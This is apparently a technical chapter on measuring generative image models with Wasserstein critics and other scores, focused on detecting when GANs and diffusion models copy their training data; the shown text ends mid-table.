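Researchers can look for copying, which a diversity score misses, by using an independent critic to compare generated images with real ones, both those the generator trained on and those held out from its training. They train the critic to score held-out real images higher than generated ones. The difference between the two average scores estimates the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated images, on an unknown scale.

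### The Wasserstein distance

Imagine each distribution as a pile of earth spread over the space of all possible images. A transport plan specifies how much earth to move from each point of the first pile to each point of the second. The cost of a plan is the average distance that the earth travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W(P, Q) = min E[ ‖x − y‖ ]

The minimum is over all plans that pair points x from P with points y from Q. For images, ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values.

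Suppose the real data are the points 1 and 5, and a generator produces 0 and 4 equally often. Moving 0 to 1 and 4 to 5 shifts the points by 1 on average. Moving 0 to 5 and 4 to 1 shifts them by (5 + 3)/2 = 4 on average. The distance between the two distributions is the smaller average, 1.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) uses two parallel lines to explain why the Wasserstein distance suits generators. Each line has one distribution spread evenly along it, and the lines are a distance θ apart. The Wasserstein distance is θ, so it shrinks steadily as the lines get closer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original GAN game measures when the discriminator is optimal, is log 2 for every θ except 0, so it doesn't show how far apart the lines are. Real and generated images may likewise occupy thin regions of image space that hardly overlap.

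### The dual form

Nobody can search through all transport plans between two distributions of photographs. A theorem known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives the same distance in a form that a neural network can approximate:

W(P, Q) = max { E[f(x)] − E[f(y)] }

Here x comes from P and y from Q, and the maximum is over all functions f whose slope never exceeds 1. This limit means that the scores f gives to two points can't differ by more than the distance between them. The Wasserstein distance is the largest gap between the average scores of P and Q that any such function can produce.

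The gap in average score can't be larger than the distance. If a plan moves earth between x and y, then f(x) − f(y) is at most ‖x − y‖. Averaging this over the whole plan shows that the gap is at most the average distance the plan moves earth. This holds for every plan, including the one with the smallest average. The harder part of the theorem is that some function reaches this limit.

In the example, f(x) = x is such a function. Its average is 3 on the real points and 2 on the generated ones, and this gap of 1 equals the smallest average distance any plan moves the points. Without the limit on the slope, f(x) = 100x would also be allowed and would give a gap of 100 for the same points.

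### Why a network gives only an approximation

The critic is a neural network that approximates the best function f. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, list at least three sources of error. The network can represent only some functions and obeys the slope limit only approximately, the averages are estimated from samples, and training may not reach the best function. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also notes that the method does not guarantee that a neural critic finds the exact solution.

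The scale is a separate problem. If the slope can be as large as K instead of 1, the largest gap becomes K × W. K depends on the network and on how researchers limit its slope. They usually don't know K, so a reading of 12 has no meaning by itself. For this reason, Arjovsky and colleagues, who used a critic to train generators, did not yet claim to have a new way of evaluating them. They noted that the unknown factor makes it hard to compare models with different critics, and that a critic of limited capacity may give an estimate far from the true distance.

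### Two ways to limit the slope

Arjovsky and colleagues used weight clipping. After every update, they reset any critic weight that had moved outside the range from −0.01 to 0.01. This limits the slope because each layer can then stretch the difference between two inputs only by a limited factor, and the slope of the whole network is at most the product of these factors. But the product depends heavily on the network's design. With ten layers, the limit is 1,024 if each layer can at most double a difference, and about 0.001 if each layer shrinks it to half or less.

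*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) calls weight clipping "a clearly terrible way" to limit the critic's slope, but uses it because it is simple and already performs well. A wide clipping range slows the critic's training because the weights take a long time to reach their limits, while a narrow range can make the training signal vanish in a network with many layers. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) similarly says that clipping takes little computation but may reduce what the network can represent.

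Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, demonstrated this loss of capacity on simple artificial data. They used the real data plus random noise as fixed "generated" data and trained critics until they stopped improving. The clipped critics learned very simple functions that missed the finer shape of the data, so such a critic might overlook a real difference between two sets of images.

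Their alternative is the gradient penalty, which leaves the weights free and charges the critic for having the wrong slope. The critic is trained to maximise

E[f(x)] − E[f(y)] − λ E[ (‖∇f(z)‖ − 1)² ]

where x is a real image, y a generated one, and ‖∇f(z)‖ the slope of the critic at the image z. To obtain z, the method picks a random point on the straight line between a real and a generated image. Checking the slope everywhere would be impossible, and Gulrajani and colleagues proved that the best critic has a slope of exactly 1 along the lines between points that the cheapest plan pairs up. The penalty uses randomly paired images because nobody knows that plan. With their usual setting of λ = 10, a slope of 1.2 everywhere costs 0.4 and a slope of 3 costs 40.

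The gradient penalty discourages steep slopes but, as *Point Cloud GAN* (2018) points out, doesn't guarantee a limit on the critic's slope, so the critic's estimate may be larger than the true distance. Clipping guarantees a limit, though an unknown one, and the paper proposes using both together.

### How far off the readings are

In *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (2022), Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev tested critics on pairs of image sets with known distances. They took images from a trained generator and moved each one along a path chosen so that the cheapest plan, and therefore the true distance, could be calculated. The gradient-penalty critic overestimated the distance every time:

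| Image pair | True distance | Gradient-penalty critic | W + W²/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, second pair | 18.82 | 36.16 | 36.5 |
| CIFAR-10, first pair | 29.66 | 66.25 | 73.6 |
| CelebA, second pair | 29.78 | 64.38 | 74.1 |
| CelebA, first pair | 58.24 | 212.07 | 227.8 |

The last column comes from a rough calculation that explains most of the error. Suppose the critic has found the best function but multiplies it by K. Its training objective is then K × W − λ(K − 1)², which is largest when K = 1 + W/(2λ). With λ = 10, the reading K × W is W + W²/20. When the sets are far apart, a steeper slope raises the objective because it increases the gap by more than the penalty.

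For the two CelebA pairs, the first true distance is about twice the second, but the first reading is 3.3 times the second. So even with the same critic design, a researcher can't conclude from the readings that one generator is three times as far from the data as another. The order of the readings is more trustworthy, since W + W²/20 always rises with W. The weight-clipped critic gave readings far above 100 for all four pairs.

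Korotin and colleagues also found that the gradient-penalty critic accurately indicated the direction in which to change each image, with a cosine similarity to the correct direction of 0.92 to 0.96. A generator needs only this direction in training, but an evaluation relies on the critic's reading, which is less accurate.

Critics can also underestimate the distance. Mallasto and colleagues trained simple critics for only 500 steps on sets of 512 MNIST digits. The true distance was 12.65, but the gradient-penalty critic estimated it at 4.25 and the clipped critic at 2.10. With 64 digits per step instead of 512, the estimates fell to 1.54 and 1.12. A fair comparison between generators therefore requires the same critic network, slope constraint and training procedure, including the batch size and number of updates.

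### The procedure

Danihelka and colleagues turned the critic into an evaluation tool. For a finished generator, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train the generator on the training set only, keeping the validation and test sets aside.
2. Train a new critic to maximise its average score on validation images minus its average score on generated images, with a limit on its slope.
3. Use the critic's gradients only to update the critic. In GAN training, they would also tell the generator how to improve its images, but here they never reach the generator.
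4. Stop updating the critic and compute its average score on the training images, the test images and a fresh batch of generated images.
5. Subtract the generated average from each of the other two. The results are the estimated distances from the generated images to the training set and to the test set.

Danihelka and colleagues kept updating the critic while the generator was still training, so they could plot how the distances changed over time.

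Suppose a generator has memorised the training points 0 and 4, and the validation points are 1 and 5. The critic learns to separate {1, 5} from {0, 4}, and f(x) = x does this as well as any function with a slope of at most 1. The average score is 3 on the validation points and 2 on the generated points, so the distance to the validation set is 1. The average on the training points is also 2, so the distance to the training set is 0. If a generator copies its whole training set in equal proportions, its distance to the training set is 0 whatever function the critic has learned, because the generated and training sets are identical.

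Danihelka and colleagues deliberately score the training images with a critic trained only on validation and generated images, which they call "misusing" the critic. If the generator has not overfitted, the critic should score training and test images similarly, because both come from the same source and the critic was trained on neither. If the generated images resemble the training images too closely, the critic should give the training images low scores, as it does the generated ones.

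The generated average drops out when one distance is subtracted from the other:

distance to test set − distance to training set = average score on test images − average score on training images

With large sets, chance has little effect on this gap. If each set contains 20,000 independent images, the standard error of the gap is 1% of the standard deviation of individual scores. The sets need to come from the same source. In the four-point example, the training and validation averages differ by 1 only because the sets are small, so a real test needs far more data.

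### Why not use the critic from training?

A Wasserstein GAN's own critic learns from the training images and can overfit them. Gulrajani and colleagues trained large GANs on only 1,000 MNIST digits and compared the critic's distance estimates for training and validation digits, which diverged. With the gradient penalty, the training estimate gradually rose while the validation estimate fell. They attributed this to the critic overfitting faster than the generator.

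Overfitting in the critic can hide overfitting in the generator. A critic that has memorised training images gives them high scores, which makes the training and generated images look further apart. Memorisation by the generator makes them look closer, so the two effects can cancel if both happen at once.

An independent critic can itself overfit to the validation images, which makes its estimate of the distance to the validation set too large. A check for overfitting in the generator should therefore compare the distances to the training and test sets. If these differ greatly, the generator may have overfit. A large difference between the validation and test distances is a sign that the critic may have overfit.

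Adlam, Weill and Kapoor (2019), in *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, found more evidence against relying on the training critic. On CIFAR-10, its distance estimate for test images stayed around zero, the value a random critic would give, even as the generated images improved. Estimates from critics that took no part in training the generator fell as the images improved.

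### The Real NVP experiment

Danihelka and colleagues tested the independent critic on the invertible networks they had trained both by maximum likelihood and as Wasserstein GANs. These networks, called Real NVPs, turn noise into an image through 7, 13 or 19 reversible steps. The training images were MNIST digits and CelebA faces reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The independent critic always had the same network architecture and weight clipping.

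The critic ranked the likelihood-trained face generators in the expected order, with the deepest network closest to the validation set. The shallowest network also ranked last by exact likelihood. This agreement is encouraging because the critic had no access to the likelihoods, but a random ranking of only three models would be right one time in six.

On CelebA, the generated images were much closer to the training images than to the test images under both training methods. The distance to the test set was only slightly smaller than the distance to the validation set, so the critic had overfitted very little. Danihelka and colleagues concluded that the generators were overfitting the training set.

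The likelihood-trained generators had slightly worse likelihoods on validation images than on training images, which also indicates mild overfitting. For the GAN-trained generators, the likelihoods on training and validation images overlapped, so the critic detected a difference that the likelihoods did not show, and nothing else in the experiment confirms it. A useful check would be to measure the critic's gap very early in training, before a generator can have learned anything about individual photographs. A large gap at that stage would mean that the training and test sets differ for some other reason.

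The distance to the validation set gradually increased for some GAN-trained generators as training continued, and Danihelka and colleagues warned that looking at the samples can be misleading in such cases. The shallowest and deepest GAN-trained generators ended up at roughly the same distance, although the deepest had clearly done better under maximum likelihood. Both had trained against critics of the same design, and the researchers found in several experiments that this critic strongly influenced the generator's quality.

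The independent critic was then used to compare two kinds of training critic, whose own distance estimates were not comparable because their designs differed. The new kind received an extra batch of 64 generated images as background information, so that it could adapt quickly whenever the generator changed. To make the task harder, the training critics received two updates per generator step instead of the usual five. The generator trained with the ordinary critic then failed to produce images resembling the data, while the new critic still worked. The independent critic, which still received at least five updates per step, measured both generators on the same scale.

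Comparisons between GANs and other generators need more caution. The GAN-trained networks learned against one weight-clipped critic, and the evaluation used another. Although the two critics never shared gradients, they may miss similar flaws, which would favour the GAN-trained networks over those trained by maximum likelihood.

### What Rosca and colleagues changed

A month later, Rosca and colleagues used the independent critic to compare several kinds of GAN. They made three changes, one of which was to replace weight clipping with the gradient penalty. This should let the critic learn more complicated functions, but it also changes the scale of the critic's readings, so readings from the two papers are not comparable.

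They also reported the negative of the distance between the generated images and the test set, so that higher values are better, as with the Inception Score. Using the test set is sensible because the critic hasn't trained on it. If the generator were perfect, test images and fresh generated images would come from the same distribution, and any fixed critic would give them the same average score apart from sampling error. The exact distance between two finite samples can be well above zero even when both come from the same distribution. Mallasto and colleagues' true distance of 12.65 was between sets of digits that both came from MNIST.

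The third change was meant to reduce overfitting by the critic. Rosca and colleagues started training it halfway through the generator's training, which gave it less time to memorise the validation images. It could still overfit, because the generators trained on CelebA for 200,000 steps, which left 100,000 for the critic. With one update per step and 64 images per update, it would train on each of the 19,867 validation images about 320 times. The researchers therefore also compared the critic's loss on validation images with its average loss on the whole test set during training. If the critic were memorising validation images, the two curves would move apart.

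### The gap and the single distance

Rosca and colleagues reported only the distance to the test set, not to the training set. They described it in one place as a measure of overfitting and mode collapse, and in another as a measure of overfitting and low-quality samples. All three problems can increase the distance, so readers can't tell from a poor score which one is present. On CelebA, for instance, the critic's score for α-GAN correlated strongly with the diversity score.

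The four-point example illustrates the difference. The training points are again 0 and 4, and the validation points are 1 and 5. For simplicity, the validation points also serve as the test set.

| Generator | Output | Critic's score for a point x | Distance to held-out points | Distance to training points | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises | 0 and 4 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Collapses | always 2 | distance of x from 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
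| Produces unrealistic points | −3 and 9 | minus the distance of x from 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The generator that memorises is the best of the three if we look only at the distance to the held-out points. Only the gap between its distance to the training points and its distance to the held-out points shows that it memorises. The other two generators are further from the data, but each is equally far from the training points and the held-out points, so their problem isn't overfitting.

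The gap can't replace the distance either. Noise should be about as far from the training images as from the test images, so a generator that produces only noise should have a gap near zero and a very large distance. To tell both how good a generator is and whether it has overfitted, researchers need to report the distances to both sets.

*An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (2018) recommends reading distances computed without a critic in the same way. If a generator memorises part of its training set, its output should be significantly farther from held-out images than from the training images.

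A gap can also appear when the generator has copied nothing, because training doesn't fully determine the critic's scores on other data. For the collapsed generator in the table, the critic could give the point 0 any score from 0 to 2 without changing the distance to the held-out points. If that score were 0, the distance to the training points would be 1 instead of 2, creating a gap of 1. Separate test images reduce this problem because the critic hasn't trained on them either, so any arbitrariness in its scores should affect training and test images about equally.

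Adlam and colleagues avoided it in another way. They split the training data in half and trained a GAN on one half. Then they trained two new critics, one to separate the generated images from the half used to train the GAN and one to separate them from the other half. Each critic thus measured a distance to images it had trained on. A larger distance to the half not used to train the GAN would suggest overfitting.

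They expected to find overfitting when the generator was large relative to its discriminator, but found none on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) or CelebA. In one case on CIFAR-10, the distance to the unseen half was larger, but the difference disappeared when they measured it with larger critics. A gap measured with only one critic design is therefore weak evidence of overfitting.

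Their result for CelebA differs from that of Danihelka and colleagues, who found a clear gap on the same dataset. One group used ordinary convolutional networks as generators, and the other used invertible networks of up to 76 layers. The critics also differed in how they limited the slope and in which real images they learned from. Without a test of the same generator by both methods, it is unclear whether the ordinary generators overfitted less or the method used to test them was less sensitive.

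## Whether a critic can catch a generator that copies its training data

The two CelebA experiments don't show how well a critic detects copying, because nobody knew independently how much their generators had copied. A clearer test uses a generator that only copies. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) ran such a test in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* by comparing a trained GAN with its training set.

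### A trained GAN against a memorised training set

The GAN was a WGAN-GP trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The researchers scored its output, then scored the training images as if a generator had produced them.

| Score | Better when | Trained GAN | Memorised training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | higher | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID to training images | lower | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID to test images | lower | 38.6 | 5.63 |
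| Critic distance to training images | lower | 12.8 | 0.00017 |
| Critic distance to test images | lower | 12.9 | 14.7 |

The GAN scored better than the copied training images only on the critic distance to test images. The copies were real photographs and looked better than anything this GAN could generate, so they scored much better on the Inception Score and on FID, even when the researchers computed FID from test images.

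The critic measured the memorised set as 14% further from the test images than the GAN's images, a fairly narrow margin. Chance in the critic's training is unlikely to explain the difference, because when the researchers measured another GAN 50 times, the standard deviation was only about 0.5% of the mean. The choice of GAN matters more. In a second comparison, the GAN scored 12.97 and the training set 14.62, but this GAN was the best of 64 with randomly chosen settings, and a less well-tuned one might have scored worse than the training set.

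The copying is much easier to see in the difference between the two critic distances. The distances to the training and test images differ by 0.1 for the GAN and by 14.7 for the memorised set. The copying also shows up in FID if researchers compute it once against each set of images, since the GAN gets 38.6 both times while the memorised set gets 0.51 and 5.63.

Gulrajani and colleagues still wanted the test distance alone to rank the GAN first, because they were designing a benchmark on which researchers would compete. They argued that a generator should at least score better than a copy of its training set, and that a benchmark is of little use if copying wins.

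### Why the critic penalises copies

For each measurement, the researchers used a gradient penalty to train a new critic, a small network with three convolutional layers. They trained it on test images and generated images for 100,000 updates. Each update used 256 generated images, for a total of 25.6 million.

The GAN could supply new images throughout, but the memorised set had only 50,000. Each of these appeared about 512 times, often enough for the critic to learn individual images and give them low scores, which increased the measured distance. The critic detected the copying by overfitting, which is usually a fault in a critic.

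Scores that need only a few images can't detect copying in this way. Suppose m images are enough to estimate a score accurately. A copier that stores m² images from a good generator will get nearly the same score as the generator, because m random draws from the stored images contain no repeats about 61% of the time, and a sample without repeats could equally have come from the generator. If m² is 50,000, the size of a typical training set, m is about 224.

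The researchers then measured how many training images a copier would have to store to beat a GAN. They used ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels and a WGAN-GP that they expected to produce at least about 100,000 visibly different images.

| Score | Generated images used | Stored images needed to beat the GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | 50,000 | 32 |
| FID | 50,000 | 1,024 |
| Critic with a quarter of the channels per layer | 25 million | 32,768 |
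| Full critic | 25 million | more than 1 million |

A generator that only copies 32 stored photographs could beat the GAN on the Inception Score. The critics were far harder to beat, but the smaller critic was much easier to beat than the full one, so the result depends heavily on the critic's design. It should also depend on how long the critic is trained, because after 1,000 updates instead of 100,000, the critic would have processed each of 50,000 stored images only about five times.

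### When the critic overfits the real images

The critic can also memorize the real images. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so in 25.6 million draws each appears about 2,560 times. In 2017, Gulrajani and colleagues saw a GAN's own critic overfit and warned that its readings might then no longer track image quality. The same applies to an independent critic.

One remedy is to use more held-out images. To find out how much this matters, the 2020 team trained 64 GANs on 50,000 small ImageNet photographs and measured each GAN's distance to a test set of 10,000 images and to another of 1.29 million. The small test set gave biased distances, but they correlated strongly with those from the large set. A small test set may be good enough for ranking similar GANs. The team didn't test other kinds of generator in this experiment.

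Another remedy is to repeat the measurement with fresh test images. The team trained a larger GAN, with 18 million parameters, on 50,000 photographs. Every 2,000 steps they trained three critics from scratch, two with separate sets of 10,000 test images and one with 10,000 training images. The choice of test set made a negligible difference to the measured distance, but the distance to the training images was substantially smaller.

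Each set had its own critic, as in the experiments of Adlam and colleagues, so this test avoids the weakness of the Real NVP test. The gap is therefore good evidence that the GAN had overfitted, but not that it was reproducing whole photographs.

Changing the software framework can change a critic's scores, so Gulrajani and colleagues call it "absolutely crucial" that all studies use the same implementation. A fixed critic may still favour generators trained against a similar critic. A large distance to the test set is not evidence of copying. On CIFAR-10, two generators trained by likelihood were further from the test images than the memorised training set, which scored 14.62. PixelCNN++, which draws an image one pixel at a time, scored 16.17, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress and reconstruct images, scored 18.11.

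### Hiding copies with noise

The critic detects a memorised set by training on the same images repeatedly, so a copier can defeat it by making every copy slightly different. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2020) showed this on MNIST digits. Its copier picked a stored training digit at random and added fresh noise each time. With strong noise, a copier with 1,000 digits got a much better score than one with all 60,000 digits and no noise, although its images looked worse. The critic, a plain network with three hidden layers, gave about the same score to noisy copies of 10,000 digits and of 60,000.

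They proposed drawing a fixed set of generated images before training the critic, so that the noise no longer changes. With a fixed set of 60,000 images, adding noise made the score worse, as it should. They also trained real GANs on subsets of the digits and found only a small difference between fixed and fresh samples, so ordinary GANs seem to benefit little from this loophole.

However, the remedy weakens the original test. If the fixed set is the same size as the training set, a perfect generator loses its advantage over one that copies, because its 60,000 images are as easy to learn as 60,000 training images. The fixed set has to be much larger than the training set for a generator to benefit from producing new images.

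### Large training sets and small critics

Even without added noise, a critic can't detect copying from a large enough training set. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a critic with p parameters can't distinguish a distribution from a large enough random sample of it. For a critic whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, the average scores of the two differ by at most ε, with very high probability, once the sample contains at least

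m = c · p · log(Lp/ε) / ε²

images. Here c is a constant and L limits how fast the critic's output changes as its parameters change.

The proof first bounds the error for a single critic. The critic's average score over m random images differs from its average over the whole distribution by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2mε²). There are infinitely many possible critics, but those with nearly the same parameters give nearly the same scores, so it is enough to check a finite grid of roughly exp(p · log(Lp/ε)) critics. If m is large enough, the probability of an error stays close to zero even when multiplied by the size of the grid, so it is very likely that no critic of this size can tell the sample from the full distribution.

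A generator that copies its training set passes the critic's test. Giving the critic more real images doesn't help it detect the copying, because its number of parameters is what limits it.

The theorem guarantees that a large enough set will pass, but not that the critic will catch a smaller one. The critic in the CIFAR-10 test had about a million parameters, judging by its layer sizes. With ε = 0.1, p/ε² is about 100 million, even before including the constant and the logarithm. That is far more than the 50,000 stored images in the test, so the critic's success against them is consistent with the theorem.

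Modern training sets can be much larger. LAION-5B, which developers have used to train text-to-image systems, has more than five billion images. If a generator reproduced five billion images equally often and the critic trained on 25.6 million of its outputs, about 99.5% of those outputs would appear only once, so the critic would have almost no chance to learn individual copies. Comparing training and test distances wouldn't help much either, because any 10,000 training images would make up only one in 500,000 of the generator's outputs.

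A larger critic can distinguish larger sets, but it also overfits a small test set more easily, so it needs more held-out images. The exact Wasserstein distance has no such capacity limit, but it can be large even between a distribution and a sample from it. Arora and colleagues considered a high-dimensional bell curve whose points lie about 1 from its centre. The distance between this distribution and any sample of realistic size from it is at least 1.1. The exact distance would therefore be large for a copier, but also for a perfect generator that researchers can judge only from a sample.

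### Partial copying

Only some of a generator's images may be copies of training images. *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* simulated this with real photographs of faces and bedrooms. The researchers made sets of 2,000 images, taking a growing share from the training set and the rest from held-out data. For each set, they computed the distance to separate validation images minus the distance to the training images.

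This gap grew with the share of copies for the Wasserstein distance, for FID and for two other measures. One was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarities within and between two sets:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are real images, y and y′ are generated ones, and k is a similarity function. The result is 0 if the two distributions are the same.

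The other was a nearest-neighbour test, which pools equal numbers of real and generated images and guesses that each image is the same type as its closest neighbour. If the two distributions match, about half the guesses are right. If every generated image is an exact copy of a real one, the closest neighbour is always of the other type and the accuracy is 0. The Inception Score did not respond to the copies.

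The researchers calculated the Wasserstein distance in this experiment directly, by finding the optimal transport plan between features from an image classifier, rather than training a critic to estimate it. The result therefore supports comparing distances to training and held-out images, but not using a critic to measure those distances. The test was also easy, because all the images were real and the sets differed only in how many copies they contained.

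The same researchers looked for overfitting in real GANs trained on about 180,000, 2,000 and 10 faces. MMD and the nearest-neighbour test detected it only in the GAN trained on 10. The researchers also found it difficult to make a GAN memorise even 50 images. These results agree with those of Adlam and colleagues, who found no overfitting in ordinary GANs. They do not agree with the gap that the 2020 critics showed for a GAN trained on 50,000 photographs. That GAN may have overfitted more, or the critics may have been more sensitive.

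### Measuring closeness to the training set

Other tests look for copying directly, by measuring how close each generated image is to the training set. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, compare these distances with those of held-out images:

1. For each of n held-out images, find the distance to the nearest training image.
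2. Do the same for each of m generated images.
3. Count U, the number of pairs of one held-out and one generated image in which the generated image is further from the training set.
4. Compare U with mn/2, its expected value if there is no copying:

Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

A strongly negative Z means that the generated images are too close to the training set. Suppose there are 1,000 images of each kind, and the generated image is further from the training set in 40% of pairs instead of 50%. Then U is 400,000, the denominator is about 12,900, and Z is about −7.7, which is far too low to be due to chance.

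A generator may copy in one region and draw badly in another, and the two effects can cancel. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the images into clusters, compute Z in each, and average the results. On MNIST, one VAE had Z = −8.54 in one cluster and Z = +3.30 in another. Every cluster needs enough held-out images, and ImageNet provides only 50 per class, which limited them to three clusters.

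They also tested BigGAN, a large ImageNet generator, on three classes. They varied its truncation, a technique that avoids extreme noise inputs to get better but less varied images. At nearly every setting, BigGAN's images were closer to the training set than real ones were. This may not mean that BigGAN copied, since typical images of a class such as coffee may be close to many training photographs anyway.

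*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* found evidence for this alternative explanation. The researchers replaced the training set in the calculation with test images, which the generators had never had access to and so could not have copied. The results hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that the test mostly responded to a loss of variety. The test is still used, and *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) applies the version without clusters to generators of three-dimensional shapes.

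Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, tried to combine copying, quality and diversity in one score, the FLD. It modifies the Parzen window estimate by using learned features instead of pixels. It also gives the bump of probability around each generated image its own width, chosen to fit the training images as well as possible. The best-fitting bump around a near-copy of a training image is extremely narrow and gives almost no probability to any other image. Copies therefore add little to the probability of the test images, which makes the score worse.

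Jiralerspong and colleagues tested whether different measures could detect copying by gradually replacing good generated images with altered training images, such as blurred or cropped ones. Only the difference between Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD) on training and test images consistently detected the copies under every alteration. The test by Meehan and colleagues missed them only under the largest alterations.

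A negative difference means that the generated images fit the training set better than the test set. It tended to be larger for better generators:

| Dataset | Generator | FLD on test images (lower is better) | Training minus test FLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BigGAN-Deep (GAN) | 9.28 | −0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 5.58 | −0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | iDDPM-DDIM (diffusion) | 5.63 | −0.33 |
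| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 8.46 | −0.40 |
| ImageNet | LDM (diffusion) | 3.41 | −0.74 |
| ImageNet | DiT-XL-2 (diffusion) | 1.98 | −0.99 |

DiT-XL-2 had both the best score and the largest difference. But *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* searched 100,000 images from each of 41 generators and found no conclusive pixel-level copies on ImageNet. Fewer than 0.5% of DiT-XL-2's images closely reproduced the content of a training image. The large difference must therefore reflect something broader than copied photographs. On CIFAR-10, which contains many duplicates, most of the generators produced exact copies.

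### Copying in diffusion models

Diffusion models have made copying a more pressing problem, partly because their training objective rewards it. The network learns to predict the original image from a noisy one. For a finite training set, the best possible prediction from a noisy image x is a weighted average of the training images xᵢ, with weights proportional to

exp( −‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ² )

where σ is the amount of noise. Suppose the training set consists of the numbers 0 and 4, and the noisy input is 1. With σ = 2, the best prediction is about 1.08. With σ = 0.5, it is almost exactly 0, the nearest training point. As sampling removes the noise, a network that had learned this rule perfectly would end up at a training image every time. As *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) explains, diffusion models can produce new images only because they learn the rule imperfectly.

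How closely a generator copies its training data depends on the amount of data and the length of training. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025), a model trained on 5 CelebA photographs memorised them, while one trained on 10,000 produced new faces. The paper also found that a model can memorise duplicated training images while generalising from the rest. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) tracked several models, including Stable Diffusion, during training and found that even very large models learned to generalise before they began to memorise. Memorisation began later with larger training sets. The paper therefore suggests stopping training early. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) also cites evidence that memorisation rises with training time and falls as the training set grows,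 and *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) describes the same transition from new images to copies.

Without a critic, researchers can still compare how well a diffusion model removes noise from training images and from held-out images. *Beyond Sample Copying* found that the difference in error between training and validation images grew during training, whether or not any particular output was a copy.

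The recent work on copying covered here makes little use of trained critics. *SolidMark* (Kriplani, Pham and colleagues, 2025) reviews the measures used for diffusion models and compares only pixel distances, feature similarities and its own method. Some researchers may still use critics, but a critic's average score is poorly suited to detecting rare copies. If 0.5% of a generator's images were copies and the gap shrank in proportion, the gap of 14.7 for the memorised CIFAR-10 set would fall to about 0.07, about as large as the variation between repeated measurements.

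*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* recommends searching for copies image by image, dividing the pixel distance from a generated image to its nearest training image by its average distance to several near neighbours. A low ratio means that one training image is unusually close. The method requires tuning and manual work, and Kriplani and colleagues found that it still produced false alarms. Among 5,000 images from a CIFAR-10 diffusion model, most of the ten strongest matches were blurry pictures in nearly one colour, which resembled other plain pictures without copying them.

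Researchers often summarise the matches by the 95th percentile of their similarities, but copies may not change this figure if they make up less than 5% of the output.

SolidMark tests whether a model has memorised its training images without judging whether two pictures are similar enough to count as a copy. Before training, Kriplani and colleagues add a border in a random shade of grey to every image. After training, they give the model one of these images without its border and ask it to fill the border in. The picture contains no clue to the shade, so a model that repeatedly gets it right must have memorised the image. But the borders have to be added before training, so the method can't test a model already trained without them.

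## What the scores show together, and whether one number could replace them

Researchers set up the memorised training set as a deliberate failure, but in ordinary training nobody knows in advance which runs will fail or how. In 2017, Fedus and colleagues compared the scores over hundreds of ordinary runs.

### Four GANs on three datasets

The paper compares the non-saturating GAN, WGAN-GP, DRAGAN-NS and GAN-GP, which is the non-saturating GAN with WGAN-GP's gradient penalty. Each method was run with 27 settings on each of Color MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, for a total of 324 runs. The results for the non-saturating GAN and WGAN-GP came from earlier work by Rosca and colleagues. For each score, the paper plots the quartiles of the 27 results, which show how much a method depends on its settings, and the ten best results, which show what a researcher can reach by tuning.

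No method scored best on every test. WGAN-GP had the best independent critic scores on Color MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it may have an advantage there because it trains against the same kind of critic. On CIFAR-10, adding either gradient penalty to the non-saturating GAN raised the Inception Score, both for the best runs and across all settings. With the penalties, the non-saturating GAN performed about as well as WGAN-GP and needed one discriminator update per generator step instead of five.

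Two DRAGAN-NS runs collapsed on CelebA, and the diversity score and the critic each ranked both of them among the five worst of the 27 runs. A random ranking would do this about 3% of the time (10 in 351). The critic also gave low scores to the WGAN-GP runs whose pictures did not look like faces.

The critic's score thus responded in the same way to two opposite problems. The diversity score was below the reference value for the collapsed runs and above it for the runs with broken faces. But each score's five worst DRAGAN-NS runs also included three without visible collapse, so a low rank is a reason to look at the images but doesn't identify what went wrong.

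### Where the scores disagree

Rosca and colleagues compared the critic and the diversity score across many α-GAN runs on CelebA. The two were highly correlated, but their best values came from different runs. This is common when some runs fail outright. If failures get very low values on both scores, the scores will correlate strongly even if they rank the good runs quite differently. A high correlation over all runs is therefore a weak reason to drop either score, since researchers mostly need help choosing among the good runs.

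On CIFAR-10, the critic preferred WGAN-GP, in agreement with the CIFAR-10 version of the Inception Score but not with the standard version.

Odena and colleagues compared variety with Inception accuracy, the share of generated images given the intended label, in each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their percentages imply roughly these numbers of classes:

| | Accuracy of 1% or less | Accuracy above 1% | Total |
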